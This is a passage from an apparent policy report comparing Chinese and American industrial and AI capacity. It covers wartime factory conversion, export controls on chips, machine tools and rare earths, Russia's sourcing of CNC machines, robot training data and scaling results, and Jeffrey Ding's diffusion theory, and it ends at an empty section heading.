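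This calculation understates the disadvantage of converting slowly, because a country that is losing a war may not last 16 months. Factories can also be attacked, as Ukraine has shown by hitting drone plants deep inside Russia. But a country that sees a war coming can begin converting its factories before the fighting starts.

The table gives a rough judgement of what civilian industry could add in wars of different lengths:

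| Weapon | Shared with civilian industry | War of a few weeks | War of a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Product and most parts | Some, from shops and warehouses | A great deal, if warheads keep pace |
| Warships | Docks, steel and some machines | Repairs and transport ships | Hulls after two or three years, if engines and weapons are available |
| Artillery shells | Machines of a similar kind | Almost nothing | A lot from the second or third year, if explosives keep pace |
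| Missiles | Some electronics | Almost nothing | Little until rocket-motor plants expand |
| Combat aircraft | Machine tools and some parts | Almost nothing | Little, and late |

The industrial-base view is therefore strongest for drones and weakest for missiles, which would do much of the damage in the opening weeks of a war at sea. American planners have reason to worry about missile supply too, because long conflicts have used up large numbers of missiles and interceptors (Renshaw, 2026, *Pressure mounts on US defense executives to boost weapons production*), and more robots in American car plants would do little to replace them.

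The military case for automation is narrower than the case for industrial capacity. Most of China's advantage in ships comes from having many yards, and Ukraine built its drone industry with few robots. Robots would matter more once a long war had drawn millions of workers into the army. A highly automated car-parts plant could then keep running with half its staff, and some of those who left could work in a shell plant. This benefit doesn't require the plant to make weapons, so it applies even to factories that fail every earlier step of the test. It does require the plant to work reliably with fewer people, which few published trials have measured.

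The length of a war is also partly a choice. A country that survives the first months with more factories than its enemy has a reason to fight on, and an enemy that knows this has a reason to settle early or not to attack. Civilian capacity could therefore affect a short war even if it produced nothing in time for it. The effect would depend on how well the enemy thinks civilian factories can be converted to military production, and a government that has read the Mesquite report might give little weight to a large number of robots.

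## How do export controls and factory programmes affect each other?

Factory programmes rely on many imported machines and materials, and governments use export controls to exploit that dependence. The controls make it harder for a rival to equip its factories but also give it a reason to build up its own suppliers. The United States restricts sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, China restricts sales of rare earths, and Western countries have blocked sales of machine tools to Russia since 2022.

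### What the controls cover

A factory that assembles pumps with camera-guided robots depends on several kinds of controlled goods. The US chip controls apply furthest from the shop floor, in the data centres where developers train large AI models. They cover the most advanced processors and the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to them. Rhodium Group reports that the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 percent of the HBM market and the American firm Micron has the rest, so Chinese buyers have no foreign supplier besides these three.

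The United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Chip design software is the most important kind of industrial software for export controls because American and allied firms have a monopoly on it. Chip designers cannot easily do without the leading tools, whereas a pump factory can choose among many planning programs.

Controls on machine tools apply to equipment used inside the factory, such as the computer numerical control (CNC) machines the pump maker needs for housings and shafts. China's rare-earth controls apply to materials, in this case the magnets in the motors that move the robots' joints.

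Export controls on materials disrupt factories sooner than controls on equipment. A motor plant that loses its supply of magnets stops when its stock runs out, but a plant that can't buy a new lathe can keep using its old one for years. Equipment controls work faster if they also cover repairs. The MATCH Act, which the US Congress is considering, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in Chinese plants or selling spare parts for them. Rhodium expects the machines to degrade and eventually fail without this support.

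### Which foreign parts can China replace?

Chinese firms can make advanced processors, but far too few of them. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC produce chips with a 7-nanometre process. The Taiwanese company TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for still finer processes. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 China could make the logic parts for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips if things go badly and more than 6 million if they go well. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. Even the lower estimate may be too high if memory runs short, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, has not yet shown it can mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

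Foreign toolmakers still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five largest foreign firms' sales in China shrank by about 3 percent a year, while those of the five largest Chinese firms grew by 36 percent a year. If these trends held across the whole market, Chinese suppliers would overtake foreign ones in a little over three years. It will probably take longer, because foreign sales had soared in 2023 and early 2024, and some of the later fall may reflect buyers who had already stocked up. Chinese firms also still have to replace the most difficult machines. Naura, the leading Chinese toolmaker, makes almost every kind except lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the chip.

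Robots themselves mostly need older chips. A humanoid may contain around 1,000 simple chips that control motors, manage power or read sensors, and China already has 40 percent of the world's capacity to make older types. The shortage therefore affects the robot's AI much more than its body.

Chinese suppliers of mechanical parts do well in ordinary grades and poorly in the most precise ones. The *Ball Screw Industry News Brief (2025–2026)*, published by the Chinese screw maker Shanghai KGG Robots, puts the domestic share of low- and mid-grade ball screws above 70 percent. Humanoid limbs often use a stronger type, the planetary roller screw. Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cited an industry estimate that Japanese and European firms held about 90 percent of the Chinese market for these in 2022. The trade outlet All About Industries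 reports that China makes about 20 percent of its high-end CNC machines, and that state media predict the share will reach 60 percent by 2030.

| Product | Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low- and mid-grade ball screws | Over 70% | Shanghai KGG Robots |
| Industrial robots | 55% (2025) | International Federation of Robotics |
| Chipmaking equipment | About 25% | Rhodium Group |
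| High-end CNC machines | About 20% | All About Industries |
| Planetary roller screws | About 10% (2022) | Cheung |

These gaps reinforce each other. Cheung explains that a precision screw needs dozens of steps of turning, heat treatment and grinding, and that foreign firms have long dominated the equipment for this work. A Chinese company that wants to make better machine tools needs better screws, which in turn require better machine tools to make.

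Reducers, the gears that slow a motor and increase its force at a robot's joint, show that Chinese firms can close such a gap. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems has held about 80 percent of the world market for one important type. Cheung reports that Green Harmonic, a Suzhou firm, had about 26 percent of the Chinese market. Rhodium cites an investor's assessment that Green Harmonic's reducers now match those of foreign leaders and cost 30 percent less. But Chinese force sensors still lag in sensitivity and ability to survive overloads, according to Cheung.

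Factory programmes can increase dependence on foreign equipment before they reduce it. Boullenois and colleagues found that China's industrial upgrading had in some cases raised demand for highly specialised imports. For example, a province that pays for a hundred new precision workshops may create orders for German grinding machines long before a Chinese firm can build equivalents.

### Does factory AI escape the chip controls?

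Luong argues that US controls target the wrong kind of AI for this competition. The controls limit the training of frontier models, but a factory that inspects parts needs only a small vision model. The factory's engineers can adapt an open-weight model within days and run it on modest hardware. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to use as the largest ones.

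This argument is convincing for systems that do one narrow job, such as machine vision or predictive maintenance, but weaker for software agents. Rhodium points out that long, multi-step tasks, often shared among several agents, need computing power on a scale that only data centres can provide.

China could lack the chips to run AI agents in all its factories even if every factory could afford them. Suppose an agent that schedules orders processes 5 million tokens, or fragments of words, a day. At $1.20 per million tokens, Luong's January 2026 price for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it would cost $6 a day. If each of China's half a million larger industrial firms ran ten such agents, they would cost about $30 million a day, or $11 billion a year. That is more than a quarter of what Bloomberg estimates China's main cloud companies invested in AI in 2025. Prices will probably keep falling,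 but firms tend to use more of a service as it gets cheaper.

Training robots also takes a lot of computing. Nvidia's Cosmos, which predicts how physical scenes unfold, includes a model with only 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. Luong gives its training data as 9,000 trillion tokens, 250 times as many as Alibaba used for the far larger Qwen3-Max. The ratio exaggerates the difference because video turns into many more tokens than text, but a model small enough to fit inside a robot can still take a great deal of computing to train. Developers who train robots in simulated factories also need powerful processors, because the computer must calculate what happens at each step of thousands of attempts.

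Chip controls delay the arrival of better robot models more than they prevent factories from using existing ones, because one company can train a model once and thousands of plants can copy it. AI agents don't have this advantage, since each one uses computing power whenever it works.

Chinese developers have responded to the chip shortage by building models that need less computing power to train and run. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, and its developer, Moonshot AI, reports that a new technique in Kimi K3 makes training about 25 percent more efficient. Developers also rent computing power abroad, smuggle chips, and train models on the output of American ones. These methods have kept Chinese models within three to fourteen months of the American frontier since 2023, by Rhodium's measure. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told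 investors in May 2026 that Chinese firms were far from able to train models as large as the biggest American ones.

The same shortage makes open-weight models more attractive to factories. Earlier in 2026, a flaw in the safeguards of Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, led to its shutdown for all users under export controls, days after launch. A plant that relied on such a model for its schedules would have had to find another immediately, whereas no government can withdraw an open-weight model that the plant has already downloaded.

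Export controls still constrain China as it shifts towards deploying AI. Rhodium expects the controls to seriously hinder Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy, because the plan includes agents as well as cameras and robots. Planners also have to divide scarce chips between the laboratories that train models and the companies that use them.

### Machine tools for Russia

Russia depended heavily on foreign machine tools when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukrainska Pravda's *Europe and China have sold Russia US$18 billion worth of machines* (2025) cites an estimate by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation, that Russia had imported 70 to 90 percent of its CNC machines. European makers were among the main suppliers. S&P Global reports that Germany's direct exports of machine tools to Russia fell from $107 million in 2021 to $4 million in 2023, and to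 $1,000 in the first five months of 2024.

China took over most of Russia's market for imported CNC machines. Espreso's *Exports of advanced machine tools from China to Russia increased tenfold* (2024), citing the Financial Times, reports that monthly Chinese deliveries rose from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. ESCU analysed customs data for January 2023 to July 2024 and found that China supplied 62 percent of Russia's imported CNC machines by value, worth $2.6 billion. Taiwan supplied 8.9 percent and South Korea 5.5 percent.

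These figures imply that Russia spent about $4.2 billion on the machines themselves. Litnarovych's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions* gives a much larger total, which also includes more than $14 billion of components and consumables. China supplied about half of those, and Switzerland another $2.6 billion.

European machines kept arriving in Russia after European firms had all but stopped selling there directly. ESCU counted more than 10,000 of them among some 22,000 machines, though they made up less than a tenth of the total value. German machines were worth about $140 million over the 19 months, many times Germany's recorded direct exports, so most must have come through other countries. The Istanbul branch of the German company Emag, for example, delivered 17 machines worth $14.7 million. Litnarovych writes that Russian military plants reportedly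 use them, including one that makes launchers for ballistic missiles.

Estimates of China's share vary. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) puts it at 20 percent before the invasion, 62 percent by the end of 2022 and 71 percent in 2024. An earlier ESCU report, as summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gave 80 to 90 percent for 2023 and 2024. The higher figure may count everything that China shipped, which includes Western machines resold from China and machines that Western-owned factories build there. The Insider found that Japan's Tsugami and South Korea's Hyundai Wia were prominent among such brands. In all the estimates, China became the main supplier.

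The controls did hurt Russia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) examined trade data on 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russia's war. Total imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period. Imports rose in only one of the six groups, CNC machines and their components.

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for these machines as China's other customers did. Part of the rise in Russian spending therefore went on higher prices rather than more machines. If Russia spent ten times as much at four times the price, it would get two and a half times as many lathes. The estimate compares average prices per item, so it would overstate the premium if Russia bought bigger or better machines than other customers did.

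Many of these Chinese machines contain foreign electronics. StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling*, a Ukrainian investigation from 2026, found that the machines the Russian distributor Promoil sold under the brands SOLEX and STANZA came from two Chinese manufacturers and one Taiwanese one. Almost all the machines in Promoil's 2025 catalogue used controllers from Siemens of Germany or Fanuc of Japan. Promoil lists the arms maker Kalashnikov and the tank maker Uralvagonzavod among its clients. Its profit rose sixfold in 2023, the year the United States sanctioned it.

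Siemens told StateWatch that it had not supplied sanctioned goods to Russia and would investigate signs of evasion. Fanuc said it requires customers to promise in writing not to send its systems there. Such promises are hard to enforce against Chinese machine builders, but supplying the electronics still gives Germany and Japan some influence over what China can sell. They could limit supplies to builders whose machines turn up in Russian arms plants, though this would risk losing business in one of the world's largest machine-tool markets and give those builders a stronger reason to buy Chinese controllers.

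The Russian case shows how one country's industry can weaken another's export controls. China already had many low-cost toolmakers with spare capacity, so Russia could replace its European suppliers within a year or two. No country could offer China a similar substitute for TSMC.

### Rare earths and magnets

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot. Such magnets are essential for high-performance motors in electric cars, robots and missiles.

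In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which added five more rare earths and would have applied to goods made abroad with Chinese material. Under Rhodium's reading, a foreign magnet or a product containing one would need a Chinese licence if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1 percent of the value of its materials. For a robot motor with $400 of materials, that is 40 cents' worth. Rhodium doubts that China could enforce this rule everywhere, but thinks the threat alone might influence other governments.

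China suspended the October measures for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension in November 2026, but only until 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licensing rules remain in force, so a magnet buyer in Michigan still needs a Chinese official's approval for dysprosium. The buyer also can't tell whether the wider October measures will return in January.

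China has suspended until 27 January 2027 a separate general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspension has thus helped civilian manufacturers more than arms makers.

Robot makers outside China probably have more to lose from these controls than arms makers do. Missile production needs far fewer magnets than car or robot production, so a government can stockpile several years' supply at modest cost. Robot makers need large quantities and compete on price. Rhodium cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that building Tesla's second-generation Optimus humanoid without any Chinese parts would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. That estimate covers all Chinese components, including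 parts that no control restricts, so it reflects Tesla's overall dependence on Chinese factories.

China's hold on these materials also makes other governments cautious. The Moscow Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that European governments are reluctant to impose major sanctions on China for supplying Russia, because they fear economic retaliation. Rhodium lists tungsten, molybdenum and magnets among the materials China could withhold if the MATCH Act passes.

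### China's proposed controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of restricted exports, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Commerce Ministry said the revision targeted no particular country and would help prevent misuse, such as using AI-written malicious code to attack infrastructure. Public comments closed on 15 November.

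China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require approval for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information infrastructure. They would also cover designs for AI chips that combine several components in one package. Chinese firms lag behind in advanced chips, so the chip ban is probably meant to keep foreign buyers or partners from acquiring their know-how.

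The draft would not restrict most factory AI. It exempts technology that developers have already published as open source or in academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to installing restricted models abroad but not to using them through an online interface. A Vietnamese shoe factory could still download an open Chinese model to inspect stitching. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted scheduling agent on the factory's servers, but it could offer the same agent online without permission.

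This distinction gives Beijing more control over its firms' foreign customers, because a Chinese company can cut off an online service. It may also make those customers wary. Part of the appeal of Chinese models abroad is that nobody can take them away, and factory owners who worry about American shutdowns have little reason to accept the same risk from China.

### What would have happened without the controls?

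Chinese industry also replaced foreign suppliers in goods that Western governments did not seriously restrict. Chinese robot makers, for example, took more than half of their home market while Chinese factories could still buy Japanese and German robots. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* notes that the new five-year plan deepens the effort where China still has gaps. Beijing would almost certainly have tried to replace foreign suppliers even without chip controls.

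The controls probably changed the pace and priorities of China's factory programmes. According to The Diplomat (2025), US restrictions on technology companies Huawei and ZTE shifted the aim of Made in China 2025 from escaping the middle-income trap, in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich, towards technological independence. Controls also changed companies' incentives. A chipmaker that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk a Chinese one, but it will help a local supplier improve if it might lose access to the foreign machine. This may explain much of the Chinese toolmakers' recent growth. Public money is another explanation, since the state's latest chip fund has $47.5 billion to invest.

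China's shortage of AI computing power is the clearest effect of the export controls, but they are not its only cause. American firms already spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, when the controls were new, and ten times as much in 2025. Some of that gap exists because American technology companies are richer.

Judging by the timing, Western controls were the main reason Russia switched to Chinese machines. It would have bought more machine tools for the war in any case, but without the controls it would probably have bought many more of them from Germany and Italy, and at lower prices.

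China's own controls also encourage others to replace it as a supplier. Rhodium cites an International Energy Agency estimate that rare-earth mining projects outside China take about eight years on average. A project that began now would start producing around 2034, and investors might abandon it if China relaxed its controls and let prices fall before then.

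## Do more robots at work produce better AI?

Chip controls limit Chinese developers' computing power, but not how much data they can collect. Luong argues that data give China a second way to improve its AI. Factories that adopt China's cheap open-weight models produce records of real work that developers can't scrape from the web. Developers use these records to improve the next model, more factories adopt it, and those factories produce more records. Luong calls this the physical loop. It runs alongside a digital loop, in which programmers build on one another's open models.

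The digital loop is easy to document because websites count downloads and adaptations. Developers have made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. There is much less evidence for the physical loop. Luong's example, the Guangdong plant with AI-assisted quality inspection, clearly gained from AI. But the loop also requires the plant's images to improve a model that somebody uses elsewhere, and Luong gives no evidence that this happened.

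The argument holds only if factories record data useful for training, the data reach the people who build models, and more data make the models better.

### What a factory records

A modern plant collects machine temperatures and vibration readings, photographs of parts, work orders and the movements of its robots. Most of this data is suited to training narrow models. For example, a furnace's log can help engineers train a model to control that furnace, but it won't help a robot learn to pick up a sleeve.

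General robot models need richer recordings than a typical welding arm produces. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues used a two-armed robot that recorded three camera views and 89 measurements of its joints, hands and wheels 30 times a second. Each recording also includes a description in words of what the robot was doing. A typical welding arm has no camera and records only its own movements, which an engineer programmed in advance. If it makes the same 20 welds on every car body, a year of its recordings contains little more information than a day's.

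Newer robots have cameras, but their data can be repetitive too. Xinhua reports a company's claim that its robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics plant without an error. That is good for the factory, but a developer would get 2,283 nearly identical recordings and no failures to learn from. AGIBOT planned to have 100 of its G2 robots deployed in the third quarter of 2026, according to the state newspaper Economic Information Daily. Working eight hours a day, they would record 800 hours daily, more than the 532 hours of robot data that Xu and colleagues collected in total. The main problem is therefore getting the robots to do many different things, rather than recording enough hours.

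Few humanoids are ready for that. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* quotes Zhu Kai, who manages a data-collection centre, as saying that fewer than 5 percent of the 23,000 humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026, or fewer than 1,150 robots, can do practical work on a production line. Zhu blames a shortage of real-world data, though he has a commercial interest in that explanation. If he is right, the loop is hard to start, because robots need data before factories will use them and can't collect factory data until factories do.

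### Who can use the data

Tang Jie's complaint that China's data are scattered applies especially to factories. A phone maker that shared recordings of its assembly line could show rivals how it builds an unreleased model. Even willing firms have trouble sharing, because robot makers use different hardware and software with few common standards, as Chang and colleagues point out. A recording from an arm with a two-fingered gripper is hard to use for a humanoid with five-fingered hands.

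The Chinese government wants more data sharing but has not made it compulsory. In the AI + Manufacturing initiative, MIIT and its partners call for "Model-Data Resonance", which involves listing the data that industry models need and encouraging firms to appoint chief data officers. In June 2026 MIIT and the regulator of state-owned firms started a programme to train humanoid robots at real workplaces. The stated aim is for training to produce data that improves the robots, which leads to wider deployment and more data. Each workplace forms a consortium with a robot maker, model developers and parts suppliers, and the members sign a contract on intellectual property and the division of profits. They are to share data only as far as security, privacy and trade secrets allow, so each workplace could end up with its own private dataset.

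Chinese accounting rules have let firms list qualifying data as assets on their balance sheets since 2023, according to Luong. This rewards factories for collecting data but may make them less willing to give it away.

A robot maker could avoid the problem by putting its own machines in many factories and keeping the recordings. It would need its customers' permission but no help from rivals. The loop would mostly benefit that company unless it published the data. The Chinese robot makers AGIBOT and Fourier have openly released some training datasets.

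### How much better do robots get with more data?

Xu and colleagues at the PrimeBot Research Institute and Peking University taught a robot to fold clothes by training a model on recordings of people steering the robot through the task with virtual-reality equipment. The robot succeeded 34 percent of the time with 30 hours of demonstrations and 84 percent with 120 hours, but 82 percent with 160 hours.

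They attribute the plateau to the kind of failure that remained. A robot sometimes gets into a position that a skilled demonstrator never would, such as holding a shirt that has half slipped out of its gripper. Additional flawless demonstrations don't teach it to recover.

The team therefore let robots work on their own. When one got stuck, a person took over, fixed the problem and handed back control, and the system saved the correction for training. Each skill received at least 5 percent of the corrections, and most of the rest went to the skills that failed most often. Over three rounds, the success rate for folding rose from 58 percent to 74, then 82, then 93 percent.

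This result supports Luong's argument, because only a robot already working produces such corrections. But the robot has to run a model that can learn, and somebody has to be ready to take over. An ordinary factory robot that jams usually just stops and logs an error. Factories also choose tasks to fill orders, so they can't easily give a robot more practice at whatever it does worst.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much corrections add, because the model that started at 58 percent had learned ten skills at once and was a different model from the one that levelled off at 84 percent. Xu and colleagues also report the gains by round, not by hours of correction, so the value of an hour of each kind of data remains unclear. A robot that succeeds 93 percent of the time is still far from ready for most factories, since it would fail 21 times an hour on a line that handles 300 items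 an hour.

Greater reliability may require much more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports tests of three tasks, inserting a peg, stacking a block and rolling a ball, with demonstrations from scripted programs or a trained controller. In all three, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, *N*:

failure rate = *k* ÷ *N*^α

The values of *k* and α depend on the task. If α is 1, the failure rate halves whenever the data double, and a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time needs 100 times as much data to reach 99.9 percent. If α is 0.5, it needs 10,000 times as much. The folding robot's results at first fit an α of about 1, as four times as many hours of data cut its failure rate from 66 to 16 percent. The same trend would have cut it to 12 percent at 160 hours, but the robot did no better than before, so the rule may hold only while new demonstrations still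 add new situations.

Precision makes the need for data grow even faster. The same tests fit this formula, where *P* is the error that the task permits and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants for each task:

log *N* = *a* + *b* ÷ (*P* − *c*)

If *c* is zero, and a robot needs 100 demonstrations to place a part within 4 mm and 1,000 to place it within 2 mm, then by this formula it would need 10,000 to place it within 1 mm. Many factory jobs require parts to fit within a fraction of a millimetre, so the 120 hours that were enough for shirts could be far too few for gearboxes.

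### Can other data replace factory data?

Developers have three main alternatives: video of people working, simulation, and people steering robots by remote control.

Video of people is cheap because it needs no robot. *EgoScale* (2026) reports training models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video filmed from the worker's point of view, then training them further for the robot itself. The average task-completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, or about 0.1 for each doubling of the data, with no sign of levelling off. Ten people working full time could film 20,000 hours in a year.

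*Motus2* (2026) compares models that all received the same final training on the robot they would control. The version trained without human video failed every attempt at five tasks. The table shows the success rates of the versions trained on human video, with 20 attempts at each task.

| Task | Human video | Human video plus extra robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Place a ball | 60% | 100% |
| Multi-finger task | 35% | 70% |
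| Attach an eraser | 90% | 100% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 55% | 90% |
| Put down a phone | 15% | 60% |
| Average | 51% | 84% |

Twenty attempts are too few for precise figures, but the gains are too large and consistent to be chance. Human video replaced much of the robot data, though not all of it. Data on human behaviour also sharply raised success in Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes.

If AI for robots comes to be trained mainly on video of people, a country's number of workers may matter more than its number of robots. China would still have an advantage, with roughly ten times as many manufacturing workers as the United States. But ten people with cameras can currently film as much as the largest of these experiments used, so workforce size does not yet limit either country.

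Chinese robot makers differ in how they use simulation. Chang and colleagues report that Galbot prefers synthetic data and built a large set of simulated hand grasps, while Unitree trains its robots in simulation to make complex movements. AGIBOT instead builds facilities where real robots practise. Simulated robots can repeat a task millions of times without breaking anything, but the simulator has to reproduce friction and the way materials bend, which is much harder for a cable or a piece of cloth than for a metal block. Galbot and Unitree both use software from the American company Nvidia, so training in simulation doesn't free China from American suppliers.

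Handheld grippers are a cheaper alternative to remote control. A person does the job directly, using a pair of grippers with cameras attached. The data that Xu and colleagues released includes about 1,000 hours of such recordings, made by more than 100 people in over 200 homes with 5,000 different garments. A single factory or laboratory could hardly match that variety.

### China's robot training grounds

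China has built facilities to produce the robot training data that its factories don't supply. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) cites a research report that counted more than 70 training grounds in operation at the end of June and more than 40 under construction or planned. At these facilities, people wearing motion sensors or headsets show robots how to do everyday and industrial jobs.

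A humanoid robot training centre in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and has full-scale replicas of 16 settings, including factories and homes, according to the Beijing government's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing* (2025). A site in Cixi, a manufacturing town in Zhejiang, has 40 robots in mock-ups of nine local industries. It can produce more than 30,000 hours of data a year, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026), which works out at about three hours per robot per working day.

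Hours are a poor measure of output, however, because many recordings are useless. According to the Reuters report *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), an experienced trainer at a centre in Liuzhou with more than 100 humanoids might get one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, a usable movement takes the experienced trainer 25 minutes and the novice two and a half hours. The centre hopes to sell its data to factories, but three staff members told Reuters it had no clear path to profit because operating costs were high and data prices low.

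The best-known public release is RoboMIND, from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it contains more than 300,000 recorded movements covering more than 700 tasks. That averages about 430 per task, whereas Xu and colleagues used about 6,000 to reach 84 percent at folding clothes, so RoboMIND is better suited to giving a model broad initial training than to perfecting one job. The 20 million downloads are the centre's own figure, and they can't all come from separate users, because there are far fewer robot developers worldwide.

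The centre also says it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data from its training base, which has more than 150 robots of 40 types. Recordings from so many types could help developers build models that work on different robot bodies. An industry standard for robot dataset quality, due to take effect on 1 November 2026, might make it easier to combine data from different sites.

The training grounds are evidence of serious state investment in robot data, but they differ from Luong's loop because their data come from staged work that people perform before the robots have real jobs. People's Daily Online's *Embodied AI training facility drives intelligent robot development in Hefei* (2026) describes a site with "no clatter of factory machinery". A robot there may never encounter the oily part or badly packed crate that would stop it in a real plant.

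### How to tell whether the loop works

The link between more robots at work and better AI is weak today. It probably exists within some companies, where engineers use a plant's own records to improve its inspection or robots, but there is little sign that data from Chinese factories in general are producing better models. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at a Chinese government research body, told Economic Information Daily that data from real workplaces would improve Chinese robot models in the medium term. An official from the industry ministry said in June that accumulating real-robot data was still a weak point.

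A robot maker could test the loop by training two versions of a model, one with recordings from its working robots and one without. It would then run both in a plant that had supplied no data and count the times people had to step in per thousand cycles. Repeating the test each time the number of working robots doubled would show whether the gains continued or levelled off, as they did with folding.

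Published results rarely allow such a comparison. *IronMind* (2026) describes the evaluation of robot models as fragmented, with many studies relying on success rates for a few tasks, and proposes standard tests that include scenes the model has not seen. The loop should bring gains like the faster set-up that JAKA reports, but better engineering could have produced that gain without any shared data.

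The government's workplace training programme could supply better evidence. Participating workplaces are supposed to measure success rates, efficiency, safety and cost, and provinces had to report results by 30 November 2026. These measures show whether a robot works at one site, but not whether data from another site helped. Officials want successful robots to move on to similar workplaces, and could then compare how long a robot takes to meet the standard at the first site and at the tenth.

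### What American companies use instead

American companies have fewer factories to learn from, but they can use most of the same substitutes. Tesla hires people to generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Emirates 24/7's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* reports that Tesla's methods include videos of people demonstrating tasks. The robot company 1X uses remote operators to help control its home robots, which could give it corrections like those that helped the folding robot. Many companies in both countries use Nvidia's simulation tools. *China can build humanoids at scale* (Chan, 2026) reports that the United States leads by some measures in the AI that controls robots, while China leads in hardware and data collection.

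Large American companies could afford to collect far more human video. Filming ten million hours, 500 times as much as the largest of these experiments used, would take 5,000 people a year and cost $250 million at $50,000 per person. Corrections from real production lines are harder to get, because a company needs factories that will let an unreliable robot work, fail and learn. China has many more such factories, and its government can instruct state-owned firms to let the robots in.

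## Does wide use of AI matter as much as having the best models?

China's many production lines are a strategic advantage only if using AI widely matters about as much as inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that wide use matters more. Other analysts think AI is an exception to Ding's theory, because a country with the best models could use them to build better ones.

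### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding argues that technologies such as electricity change the balance of power when ordinary firms throughout the economy learn to use them, which can take decades. As Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the IMF's magazine, Ding considers the widely accepted account of how great powers rise misplaced. In that account, a country invents the products of a new era, dominates the industries that make them and collects the profits until rivals catch up.

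If a new industry that makes up 2 percent of an economy doubles in size and nothing else changes, national output rises by 2 percent. A technology that makes the other 98 percent of the economy 5 percent more productive raises output by 4.9 percent, even if the country imports it.

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise during the first, Ding puts more weight on iron machinery than on the cotton mills that historians often credit. Iron machinery spread through many industries because Britain had plenty of mechanics who could install, repair and adapt it. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories, and its technical colleges trained many mechanical engineers.

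The third case is the computer. Many Americans in the 1980s feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and semiconductors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, another review of the book, reports Ding's view that this didn't happen because the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists, who brought computers into workplaces of every kind. Ding calls the institutions that train such people "skill infrastructure".

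A country can therefore be strong at inventing but weak at spreading its inventions, which Ding calls a diffusion deficit. The newsletter ChinaTalk quotes Ding's prediction that a rising power with such a deficit is less likely to sustain its rise than one would expect from its inventions. The Soviet Union is the main example. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding cites a 1969 CIA assessment that found no major Soviet industry whose average technology matched that of the United States or Western Europe.

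Ding thinks China, too, is weaker at adopting technology than at inventing it. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) sorted the indicators in a global innovation index into measures of invention and measures of adoption. China ranked about 14th on average for invention and about 47th for adoption. Ding adds in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that Chinese firms were slow to take up earlier information technologies, and that regulation and a shortage of skilled workers hinder their use of AI. So Ding's theory gives Chinese planners a good reason to push AI into factories, but it also implies that they started from behind. Ding's book concludes that the United States is currently better placed to develop the skills AI needs.

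### Weak points in the theory

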